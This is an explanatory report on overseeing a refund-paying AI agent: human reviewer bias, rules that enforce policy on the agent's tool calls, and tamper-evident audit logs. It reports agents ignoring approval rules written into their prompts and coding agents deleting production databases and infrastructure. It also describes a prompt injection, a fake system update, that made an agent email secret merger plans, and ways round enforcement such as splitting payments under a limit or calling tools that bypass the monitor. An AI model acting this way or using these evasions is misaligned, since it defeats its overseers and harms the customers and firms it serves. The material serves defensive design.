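The shop can't work out the miss rate from a log of approvals alone, because a bad refund that a supervisor approved looks the same as a good one. It needs some cases where it knows the right answer. It can plant test refunds in the queue, as the experimenters planted defects, and intercept them before any money moves. It can also have a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision.

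**Automation bias** is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its suggestions less. They may follow a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because the system raised no alert. Research on it predates AI agents by decades. In his survey of that research, Ben Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He also cites evidence that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

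Reviewers may often agree with an agent because it is usually right, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove automation bias. A better test is to give two groups of reviewers the same past refunds and show the agent's recommendation to only one group. If that group approves more of the bad refunds, the recommendation is causing the extra errors.

People supervising an agent can defer to it by checking only the option it chose. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. They also watched recordings, which they could stop, of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight more. Supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation overall. The paper's text gives an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in only ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Part of the benefit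 came from people ending a task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never noticed the others.

**Habitual approval**, or approval fatigue, sets in when requests are frequent and nearly always fine. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on repeated user approval, which creates a high risk of approval fatigue. The signs are that decision times fall over a shift, are the same for $20 and $2,000 requests, and become too short for anyone to have read the case.

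*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests how short a review can be. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the task they had given it. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. Each person spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds per decision. At that speed, one of the shop's nine reviewers would finish a day's share of 222 refunds in half an hour.

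These participants were still selective about what they approved. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some may have been happy with the unrequested phone call, so the 40% probably overstates how many actions they would have regretted. If the reviewer of the shop's random sample recognises 60% of unwanted refunds, the chance of finding at least one falls from 87% to about 70%.

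Reviewers who get fewer requests don't necessarily answer them more carefully. Another 35 participants in Yan's experiment first set their own rules for when the assistant should ask for approval, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. They still approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the first group's, because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them.

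The shop should expect **loss of vigilance**, a decline in attention when violations are rare. With 40 unwanted refunds in 2,000, a reviewer sees about 49 good ones for each bad one. Errors were far more common in the experiments above. Yan's participants faced overreach in seven of 18 actions, and half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong. The detection rates from these experiments may therefore overstate how many bad refunds a reviewer would catch in a real queue.

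The programming experiment suggests that attention may fade quickly after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If the shop's reviewers lose attention in this way, its data would show them catching a smaller share of planted refunds the longer it has been since they last saw a violation. Planting refunds also partly remedies the problem, because it makes violations less rare.

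When reviewers **lack information**, misses depend more on the type of case than on the reviewer or the hour. In the same experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 8% in another. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the billing defect immediately. If all nine of the shop's reviewers miss refunds to a changed card number, the screen probably doesn't show the original card.

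Lack of expertise has a similar effect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The weaker reviewers' confidence was not lower to match. Across all skill levels, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the defects they missed, so asking reviewers whether they are sure cannot replace testing them.

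**Backlog** is the easiest failure to see at first. Nine reviewers can handle 2,160 refunds a day, only 8% more than the shop needs. If one is off sick, capacity drops to 1,920 and the queue grows by 80 refunds a day. After a week it holds 560, and the full team needs three and a half days to clear it. Two useful measures are the age of the oldest waiting refund and the gap between arrivals and decisions. But a backlog can also disappear because reviewers have stopped reading the requests, so a short queue doesn't show that review is working.

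### Review load when output doubles

Something like this happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it merges into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

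Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer went from opening 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
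| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment, reviewed by software, or not reviewed at all.

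At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell because fewer changes went through careful review. For changes that received a commented human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above the 63 or so before volume rose. A manager who saw only the overall waiting time would have concluded that the backlog problem was solved.

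The loss of human review may have done harm that the available measures miss. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell six points, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. Counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. The researchers treat their figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

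The study also can't show whether reviewers became worse at finding defects. Nobody knows how many defects were in the code they reviewed, so the share they missed can't be calculated for either period. An approval without comments might follow ten minutes of careful reading or none. Stable reversals would be equally consistent with human reviewers never having caught many defects and with automated reviewers having taken over the job.

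The company's doubled load may be unusual because it had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, but thin review is common elsewhere. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no outside review or comment. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

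### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If review is this unreliable, requiring it could make matters worse, as Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green draws on 41 policy documents, most of them laws or proposed laws. The policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions, but the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who signed off its output.

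One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. But he cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges who depart from such scores often do so in harsher and racially uneven ways.

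The refund shop's managers could do the same. They might know that the agent gets some refunds wrong but launch it anyway because a supervisor approves every payment. When a fraudulent refund gets through, they would blame the supervisor, who had 90 seconds to review it.

How far Green's argument applies to agents depends on how badly reviewers perform. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time of the decision, whereas a supervisor can check whether a card number matches an order. People in the agent experiments caught about 40% to 60% of the errors they encountered, which is poor for a final safeguard but much better than nothing. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

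The evidence that better review design helps is mixed. The improved display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study didn't help people catch more errors. Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they did the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked no more often in the second round but recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain part of the gain, because the study had no group without feedback.

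Quotas for refusals would be a mistake. Some official guidance treats too much agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so more overrides don't necessarily reduce errors. An algorithm that needs frequent correction should be repaired or withdrawn.

His own proposal allows human review but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on it. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the decision in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review and approve the justification. A shop doesn't need public approval, but before it lets the agent pay anyone, it can meet the evidence requirement by measuring what share of planted refunds its supervisors catch. If they catch 60%, 16 of the day's 40 unwanted refunds will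 still go out, and the managers have to decide whether to launch the agent with that many errors.

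## Turning written policy into enforced rules

Software applies a $500 limit the same way to the first refund of the day and the two-thousandth, which no supervisor does. But it can't detect a badly worded limit or stop a payment that doesn't pass through it. Most of the work in policy-driven control goes into those two problems.

### From proposal to log entry

Suppose the refund agent decides to pay the $640 for the broken laptop. It produces a tool call with the order number, the card and the amount. The enforcement point intercepts and suspends the call, so no money can move yet.

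*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research system that checks an agent's calls against rules. Before evaluating the rules, FORGE collects facts about what the call contains, who is making it and what happened earlier in the session. It verifies the caller's credentials itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise claim to be somebody else. It also waits until its record includes every earlier event that might have influenced the call.

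If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point releases the call exactly as the engine checked it. If the answer is "deny", the call never reaches the payment service and the agent receives a reason. If the answer is "escalate", the call waits for a supervisor. If the supervisor approves it, the engine should evaluate the call again, because another agent may have refunded the same order in the meantime.

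Telling a blocked agent the reason helps an honest agent correct itself. In one of FORGE's tests, blocked agents used the reason to request a missing approval and try again. The reason can also help an agent get around the rule. For example, an agent told about a $500 limit may split a purchase into two payments of $320. "This order needs a supervisor's approval" is safer wording because it doesn't reveal the limit.

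The last step is to log the decision. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called AgenticRei that logs the rule that matched, the time the decision took, the issuers of any credentials and a hash of the whole rule set. The hash is a short fingerprint of the rules' text, so an investigator can later establish which version applied. AgenticRei logs the names of the facts but not their values. This protects private data, but nobody can rerun a decision from the log alone, so the shop should also record the amount.

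### Why a prompt is not an enforced rule

The shop could put its $500 limit in the agent's prompt, but a larger payment would still go out if the model ignored the limit. The model reads the prompt alongside the customer's message, which may contain text designed to override the limit.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, whose prompt told it not to leak confidential data. They asked it to summarise a document containing a fake system update, which stated that a compliance audit required the agent to email secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials. When FORGE enforced a rule against sending them, the plans were never sent, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time.

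Five trials are too few to show how often prompts fail, but the same researchers also ran a much larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether hidden instructions can divert an agent from ordinary office tasks. A prompt-based defense, which repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1% of runs. Adding enforced rules cut them to 0.9%.

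Agents can break the rules in their prompts even without an attacker. In another FORGE test, agents needed a supervisor's approval before searching a US drug-label database. With instructions alone, they broke this rule in all 15 trials, making 40 unapproved searches in total, yet all 15 final answers were correct.

The prompt is still worth keeping. An agent that knows about the limit makes fewer calls that the engine has to refuse.

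### The refund rule as code

A common arrangement, which TechTarget describes, is to write rules in Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent, and apply them where the agent calls its tools. The shop's rule in simplified Rego might look like this:

```
default decision := "deny"

valid if {
    agent == "refund-agent"
    order.customer == customer
    amount > 0
}

approved if {
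    approval.role == "supervisor"
    approval.order == order.id
    approval.amount == amount
}

decision := "allow"    if { valid; amount <= 500 }
decision := "allow"    if { valid; amount > 500; approved }
decision := "escalate" if { valid; amount > 500; not approved }
```

All the conditions inside a pair of braces must hold. The $640 refund is valid but has no approval, so only the last line applies and the engine returns "escalate". Once a supervisor approves $640 for that order, the second-to-last line applies instead.

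| Fact | Where it should come from | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | A credential that the engine verifies | Deny |
| Amount | The call that will go to the payment service | Deny |
| Customer who would receive the money | The card's owner in the payment records, compared with the order | Deny |
| Approval | The system in which supervisors approve refunds | Escalate above $500 |

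Denying by default is safer than allowing by default. The shop could have written "deny if the amount is above 500" and allowed everything else. That version would give the same answer as the rule above to every complete request from the right agent for the right customer. But if a developer renamed the field "amount" to "total", the engine would find no amount, the condition for denial wouldn't hold, and a $5,000 refund would go through. Under the rule above, the same mistake would stop every refund, and the shop would find out within minutes. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) takes the safer approach by translating agent policies into Rego rules that allow an action only when it satisfies every constraint.

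The facts a rule relies on also shouldn't come from the agent's own account of the case. *VeriGuard* (2025), a system that generates and verifies policy code, uses a language model to fill in these facts because an agent's data are often unstructured. This is flexible, but a customer who can mislead the model may be able to change the facts the rule depends on.

The approval has to match both the order and the amount, which is easy to leave out. FORGE's rules for an airline agent accept any earlier confirmation from the customer in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. The printed rule in a payments example by Joshi and colleagues checks that an approval came from the treasury, but not which payment it covers. If the shop checked approvals this way, an approval for one laptop would also cover every later refund. The shop's rule still has a smaller gap, because the same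 approval could be used to pay the same $640 twice. Paying the refund should therefore use up the approval.

### Three refunds of $200

Suppose one customer complains about three orders in a week and gets $200 back for each. Every call passes the rule, so the customer receives $600 without any review. The policy's wording covers only single refunds above $500, so the rule has failed if the policy is meant to limit how much money one person can get without review.

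The rule therefore needs a running total:

```
total := amount + unapproved refunds to this customer
                  in the last 30 days

decision := "allow"    if { valid; total <= 500 }
decision := "allow"    if { valid; total > 500; approved }
decision := "escalate" if { valid; total > 500; not approved }
```

The total is $200 after the first refund and $400 after the second. The third would bring it to $600, so that refund now waits for a supervisor. The supervisor's screen has to show the $600 total, because a $200 request looks harmless on its own.

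How to define the total is a policy choice. A total per order would miss these three refunds. A total per customer catches them, but a fraudster can still avoid the limit by using two accounts or waiting 30 days. The total counts only unapproved refunds because otherwise a customer with an approved $640 refund would need a supervisor's approval for every $10 refund over the following month.

The rule can also fail if the agent sends all three calls at once. Each check may read the total before the others have changed it, so each gets $200 and passes. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in FORGE, which may check an action against an incomplete record when a program starts several tasks in parallel. The engine can avoid the problem by adding each refund to the total as soon as it allows the refund, and subtracting it if the payment fails.

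One FORGE rule keeps a running total of the lines a coding agent has edited since its last passed security scan, and blocks further edits above 1,000 lines until a scan passes. Counting actions is easier than adding up their sizes, but weaker. In a banking example, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) sets an alarm for more than three payments in an hour, which three refunds of $200 would not trigger.

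The running total also gives supervisors more work. If it sends them 3% of the 1,900 daily refunds of $500 or less, they have 57 more cases a day, or 1.4 hours of review at 90 seconds each. The shop can get the real figure by running the new rule on last month's refunds.

### Conflicts, exceptions and stale rules

Rules that look sensible one at a time can contradict each other or leave gaps. Mavračić's banking example includes three rules for an agent that makes payments:

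- Allow a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the identity check passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the agent trusts the device and there is no sanctions match.
- Escalate if, among other things, the customer's location doesn't match or a payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more.
- Deny if, among other things, the account has a flag for money laundering.

A payment of 500 to a known payee from an unexpected location can satisfy both the "allow" rule and the "escalate" rule. A payment of 500 to a new payee satisfies none of the printed rules, and neither does a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known payee. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so others may cover these cases. But the validator that comes with the format mostly checks structure, dates and completeness, and the published schema treats each condition as plain text, so a contradiction between two conditions could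 pass validation.

Policy systems usually settle a conflict between rules by applying the strictest one. In both FORGE and Cedar, another policy language, a denial overrides a permission. This is safe, but any exception to a prohibition must then be written into the prohibition itself ("deny exports unless the compliance office has approved"). AgenticRei instead lets the policy author declare that one rule outranks another, which is clearer when different departments write the two rules, provided someone has the authority to rank them.

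Exceptions should expire. In Mavračić's format, each one needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. One example, for remote clinics, lasts 12 hours and requires approval by two people. If the shop recalls a faulty laptop, it could let the agent refund up to $800 for that model for 14 days. After that, the $500 limit returns automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore it.

A rule can also become outdated without anyone changing it. Suppose the shop gives the agent a new tool for issuing store credit, which no rule mentions. If the default is to deny, the tool doesn't work and someone complains the same day. If the default is to allow, the agent can issue credit without any check, and nobody complains.

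Joshi and colleagues address this problem with categories. Their example rule forbids agents to read protected health information, and it covers a new kind of record as soon as someone files it in that category. They argue that a rule in Rego or Cedar would leave the new record unprotected until somebody updated a list, but this is true only if the list contains forbidden records. If it contained permitted ones, the engine would refuse the new record by default. Categories avoid the need to edit every rule, but someone still has to classify each record correctly.

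### Words that resist coding

The handbook might allow "a reasonable goodwill payment" to an unhappy customer. No engine can evaluate "reasonable", so the shop has to replace the word with facts the engine can check, ask a language model to judge what is reasonable, or leave the decision to a person.

The airline rules in FORGE decide some cancellations from facts about the reservation, regardless of what the customer says. One simulated customer, who had booked by accident, tried to cancel by describing it as a change of plans. Another wanted to cancel because of a social event and kept insisting. The rules allow a customer to cancel if the reservation is in business class, is less than 24 hours old or is for a flight that the airline cancelled. They also accept insurance claims for illness or bad weather, which depend on the reason the customer gives.

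The shop could define a reasonable payment as up to 10% of the order's price, once a year per customer. This rule will block some payments that a sensible employee would have made, but staff can at least see the number and argue about it.

Using a model as the judge keeps more of the policy's original meaning. In a FORGE demonstration, a personal assistant's draft reply to a manager mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with parents. A rule used a language model to check whether the draft gave reasons for being unavailable. The engine blocked the draft, and the assistant sent only the times. Palumbo and colleagues describe such checks as probabilistic and leave their error rates under attack as an open problem, so the checks are better suited to deciding what to escalate than to approving payments.

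A model can also translate the whole handbook into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even strong enforcement depends on a correct policy, and treats reliable translation as an unsolved problem. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Those checks would reveal that the model omitted the supervisor's approval, but they would miss the split refunds because the handbook has the same gap.

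### Actions that never reach the enforcement point

FORGE's guarantee that a forbidden action will not happen holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts it relies on are accurate. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several common agent frameworks and web requests made through two common software libraries. A program that opens its own network connection bypasses the monitor, as did the second payment tool that a developer connected to the refund agent.

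The best protection is to keep the payment service's key at the enforcement point and never give it to the agent. A payment tool that someone forgot to route through that point then can't make payments, because it has no key. FORGE can do this for web requests by adding the credential only after the engine allows the call.

Attacks can also get around enforced rules through the text an agent writes. On AgentDojo, the few attacks that still succeeded after FORGE blocked the forbidden calls worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. A refund agent that can't pay $900 may still promise it to a customer in a chat, and the shop may then have to pay or argue with the customer.

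### How the rule languages compare

Published systems differ in what their rules can express, and even more in how thoroughly anyone has tested them. The table includes AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that intervene while an agent runs. Each delay in the table is for a single check.

| System | What was tested | Unwanted actions missed | Acceptable work lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
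| FORGE (permission rules that use history) | 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, five times each | Attacks succeeded in 0.9% of runs | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Under 1 ms, in a separate test |
| AgenticRei (deontic policies) | Example policies on a prototype | No figure | No figure | Under 10 ms |
| Policy Cards | Format of the example cards | No figure | No figure | No figure |
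| AgentSpec, code | 750 risky instructions | Up to about 10% | No figure | 2.8 ms |
| AgentSpec, household robot | 250 unsafe tasks, plus safe ones | None | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1.1 ms |
| AgentSpec, driving | 8 scenarios | None | No figure | No figure |

The rates are not directly comparable because each test used different agents and tasks. The losses are also measured per task, so they only approximate the false-block rate, which is measured per action.

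#### Permission rules

A permission rule determines only whether an action may go ahead. FORGE's rules are permission rules, though they can also depend on earlier events.

The FORGE test closest to the refund agent used simulated airline and retail customers. Palumbo and colleagues ran 1,968 conversations with enforcement and 1,968 without, covering 164 tasks and three models. Every agent had the written policy in its prompt. Enforcement raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Success required following the company's policy, and blocking a mistake gave the agent a second chance to do so. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on the airline tasks, falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

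On AgentDojo, by contrast, enforcement made the agents fail about a quarter of the ordinary tasks they would otherwise have completed. The type of work probably explains the difference. An airline has a fixed cancellation procedure that can be written down. AgentDojo's office tasks are open-ended, so enforcement depends on working out from the conversation whether the user asked for an action. A refund agent's work is much more like the airline agent's.

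The check itself takes almost no time, but the average run in the drug-label test grew from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

Having a governance system may matter more than which one is used. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots, and their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. The other governance systems they compared were equally good at stopping actions beforehand. Theirs was better at detecting trouble after an action had started, which a refund check doesn't do.

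#### Deontic policies

Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. A deontic policy can permit or prohibit an action, attach an obligation to it, and waive that obligation under stated conditions. In the payments example by Joshi and colleagues, an agent must not make a high-value payment without treasury approval. If it has approval, it must file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, unless the customer is exempt.

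A shop might require the agent to notify the finance team within a day of any refund above $500. This obligation arises only if the policy engine permits the refund. Joshi and colleagues say that Rego and Cedar have no construct for such obligations, although a policy author can write a separate rule that checks whether the notification happened. They regard that as a workaround, but it may be enough for a single obligation.

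The engine can impose an obligation but can't make the agent fulfil it. AgenticRei adds the obligation to the result the agent receives, sets a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. If the notification is important, the shop should have the enforcement point send it.

The evidence for AgenticRei consists of worked examples and preliminary timings on one machine, and the prototype only simulates credential verification. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), from the company SuperAgentX AI, proposes a similar design in which a decision can come with obligations such as an approval or a notification. The paper offers an architecture and a method for evaluating it.

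#### Policy Cards

A Policy Card is a structured file for one deployed agent. It contains rules that allow, deny or escalate actions, along with exceptions, events to log, the owner, review dates and links to standards such as NIST's. The card keeps the policy in one place, but it has no effect until other software enforces it.

Mavračić wrote example cards for a bank, a clinic and a military planning system, and checked that they fit the format. He leaves translating the cards into an enforceable language such as Rego or Cedar to future work. He expects gateways to enforce the rules, but also describes agents that read their own card and enforce it on themselves, which differs from following a prompt only in the file format.

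The bank's card sets a target that at most 1% of payment attempts break the policy. At the shop's volume, that would allow up to 20 refunds a day that break it. If the enforcement point works and every payment goes through it, there should be no violations, so any violation is a sign of a fault or a bypass.

#### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. Reconsideration relies on the model again, so it isn't enforcement in the strict sense.

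In the code test, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to the 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% apparently excludes 58 programs from two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless (by coincidence the same number), so about one interruption in six was unnecessary. The rules therefore caught 275 harmful programs and left 31 programs unflagged. If all 31 were harmful, the miss rate was about 10%.

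The household robot carried out no unsafe tasks under the rules, and the driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. But people wrote the code rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, and the driving rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios. New risks would probably get past the rules more often.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write the rules. These rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports that they stopped 95.56% of risky cases, and it gives the same figure for precision, the share of stopped cases that were really risky. But it also reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall is the share of risky cases stopped. The rules therefore missed either about 4% or about 29% of risky cases.

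The mistakes are more informative than the rates. Some rules protected only the files that appeared in the examples. One rule banned the robot from pouring anything, so it couldn't water a plant. A current model may do better, but whoever owns the rules should still test them on cases the examples didn't include.

### Coverage, ownership and over-blocking

The engine's log covers only the calls that reached it. Suppose 2,000 refunds pass through the engine and another 50 go out through a forgotten tool. The dashboard shows that every refund followed the rules, although the engine checked only 97.6% of them. Comparing the log with the payment provider's count reveals the missing refunds, and an automated audit can do this continuously. Without that comparison, the dashboard can make managers more confident than they were when people reviewed refunds by hand.

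Rules also need someone who can change them and is accountable for the change. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, which gradually relax an agent's limits until a powerful system is running under governance designed for a cautious pilot. When a customer disputes a decision, nobody can establish who authorised the action, because the product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy. The shop can prevent this by keeping the $500 limit in the rule set, where the log records each change as a new version, and by requiring one manager to approve any increase. That manager may not read Rego, so each rule should come with a one-sentence explanation in plain language and a few example refunds with the expected answers.

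Over-blocking often starts the creep. With a false-block rate of 5%, the engine stops 98 acceptable refunds a day. Customers complain, the queue grows, and someone raises the limit to $1,000 as a temporary measure. Every refund between $500 and $1,000 then goes out without review.

Stricter rules don't always make agents safer. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under rules that refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. They completed 62.5% under rules that checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs under the strict rules and 0.9% under the more specific ones. When the researchers stopped counting attempts that FORGE had fully blocked, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%.

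Before raising the limit, the shop should look at which refunds the engine is stopping. If most of the 98 are for goods already returned to the warehouse, the rule can check the warehouse's records and let those refunds through. If the limit has to rise in the meantime, the increase can be an exception with a named approver and an end date.

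## Building an audit that acts on what it finds

An automated audit can find the 50 refunds that bypassed the policy engine by comparing the shop's log with the payment provider's records. Under self-enforcing auditing, it also acts on them before a person has looked, which makes a false alarm more harmful. If the audit stops refunds by mistake, hundreds of customers can be left waiting for their money, whereas a mistaken alert only wastes a minute or two of a reviewer's time.

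The audit is a loop with seven steps:

1. Capture every action.
2. Protect the log against alteration.
3. Check the log for completeness against the records of the systems the agent acts on.
4. Test the actions, using fixed rules and a model that reads the record.
5. Grade each finding.
6. Respond.
7. Feed the result back into the rules.

### Writing and sealing the log

The enforcement point can write the log entry before or after it releases the action, and the order matters if the system crashes between the two steps. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an architect at IBM France, proposes writing the entry first and refusing the action if the write fails. A later entry records the outcome. The book presents a design without measurements, so all its performance figures are targets.

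Writing to the log first means that refunds stop whenever the log is down. This is worth accepting, since otherwise unrecorded payments would go out just when something is already broken. The shop might reasonably decide to let order lookups continue without the log.

The log also has to be kept long enough for someone to use it. The validator for Mavračić's Policy Cards rejects any card that sets a log retention period shorter than the interval between reviews.

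Each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it to protect the log from tampering. Anyone who changed Monday's $640 to $64 would then have to rewrite every later entry. A separate service should sign the latest hash at regular intervals, so that a rewritten chain no longer matches the signed hash. Goujon uses different keys to sign policies, decisions, permissions and logs, and lets nobody hold two of them. Someone with both the policy key and the log key could authorise an action and then erase the evidence. A small shop can get much of the benefit by keeping the log in a separate account, where the agent's developers can add entries but not edit them.

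Sealing preserves whatever the log contains, including errors, and it can't restore an entry that nobody wrote.

### Matching the log with other records

The comparison with the payment provider's records has to run in both directions.

| What the audit finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A refund with no log entry | The call bypassed the enforcement point, or the log lost the entry |
| A refund with an approval, but no sign that it passed the enforcement point | Someone authorised it, but it took another route |
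| A refund that differs from the logged amount | Something changed the call after the check |
| A log entry with no refund | The payment failed or hasn't posted yet |

Goujon specifies two tests of this kind. A system fails the log-completeness test if any action in the target system's records has no entry in the sealed log. The non-bypass test also requires each action to match both an authorisation and a record of passing the enforcement point, so even an authorised refund fails if it bypassed that point. If nobody can verify where an action came from, it counts as an agent's.

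The policy engine can't run these tests on itself, because it has no record of calls that don't reach it. Independent records may not cover every system either, and an action that an agent triggers through an ordinary script may look like the script's own. Goujon therefore wants each result published with the coverage of the records behind it. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a count of zero meant that there were no bypasses or that the records missed them.

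Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If *N* independent actions show no failures, the underlying failure rate is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. After a day of 2,000 refunds without a failure, the rate could still be almost 0.15%, or about three failed refunds a day. After a month of 60,000 without a failure, the rate is below 0.005%, or fewer than one failed refund every ten days.

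The formula suits lost log entries better than bypasses, because bypasses don't happen independently. A developer who connects a second payment tool may cause 50 unlogged refunds in a day, even after a month with none. The matching therefore has to keep running after the system has passed. Goujon plans to try the tests in banking and healthcare pilots but has no results yet.

### Whether the record answers the question

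A complete log can still leave an investigator's question unanswered. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that evidence is sufficient because a log exists. His model, DEMM, starts from a particular question about a particular decision, such as which rule allowed this $640 refund. It then classifies the evidence for seven properties of the decision as full, partial, missing or opaque. (There is a fifth category for conflicting evidence, but his software doesn't yet use it.)

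Solozobov applied the method to public accounts of three incidents with coding agents and found the same gaps in the evidence each time. Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. According to an anonymous forum post, a Cursor agent issued a command to delete a user's home folder in August 2025. In February 2026, a Claude Code session destroyed the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform.

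| Property | Example for the $640 refund | Evidence in the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and on whose authority | The refund agent, for customer service | Full |
| What the agent did | Paid $640 to the original card | Full |
| Inputs | The customer's message, the photograph and the order | Partial |
| State afterwards | Payment posted, order marked as refunded | Partial |
| Policy | The version of the $500 rule and the supervisor's approval | Missing |
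| Permissions and settings | The tools and limits the agent had at the time | Missing |
| Reasoning | Why the model chose a refund | Opaque |

Full evidence scores 1, partial 0.5 and missing 0. Opaque reasoning also scores 1, because DEMM replaces it with a description of what the agent knew, what limits applied and what it could have done. This gives 4 out of 7, or 57.1%. The full point for reasoning is generous, since the limits were among the things missing. Scoring it 0 would lower the total to 43%.

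The gap in policy evidence is more useful than the percentage. Everyone knew which agent had done what, but the public accounts didn't show which policy allowed it. The companies may have had internal records that did.

Solozobov also ran the method on 140 synthetic scenarios. Average completeness ranged from 53.6% for several agents working across separate systems to 100% for conventional rule-based software. He designed both the scenarios and the scoring, and he calls the exercise a feasibility test rather than validation.

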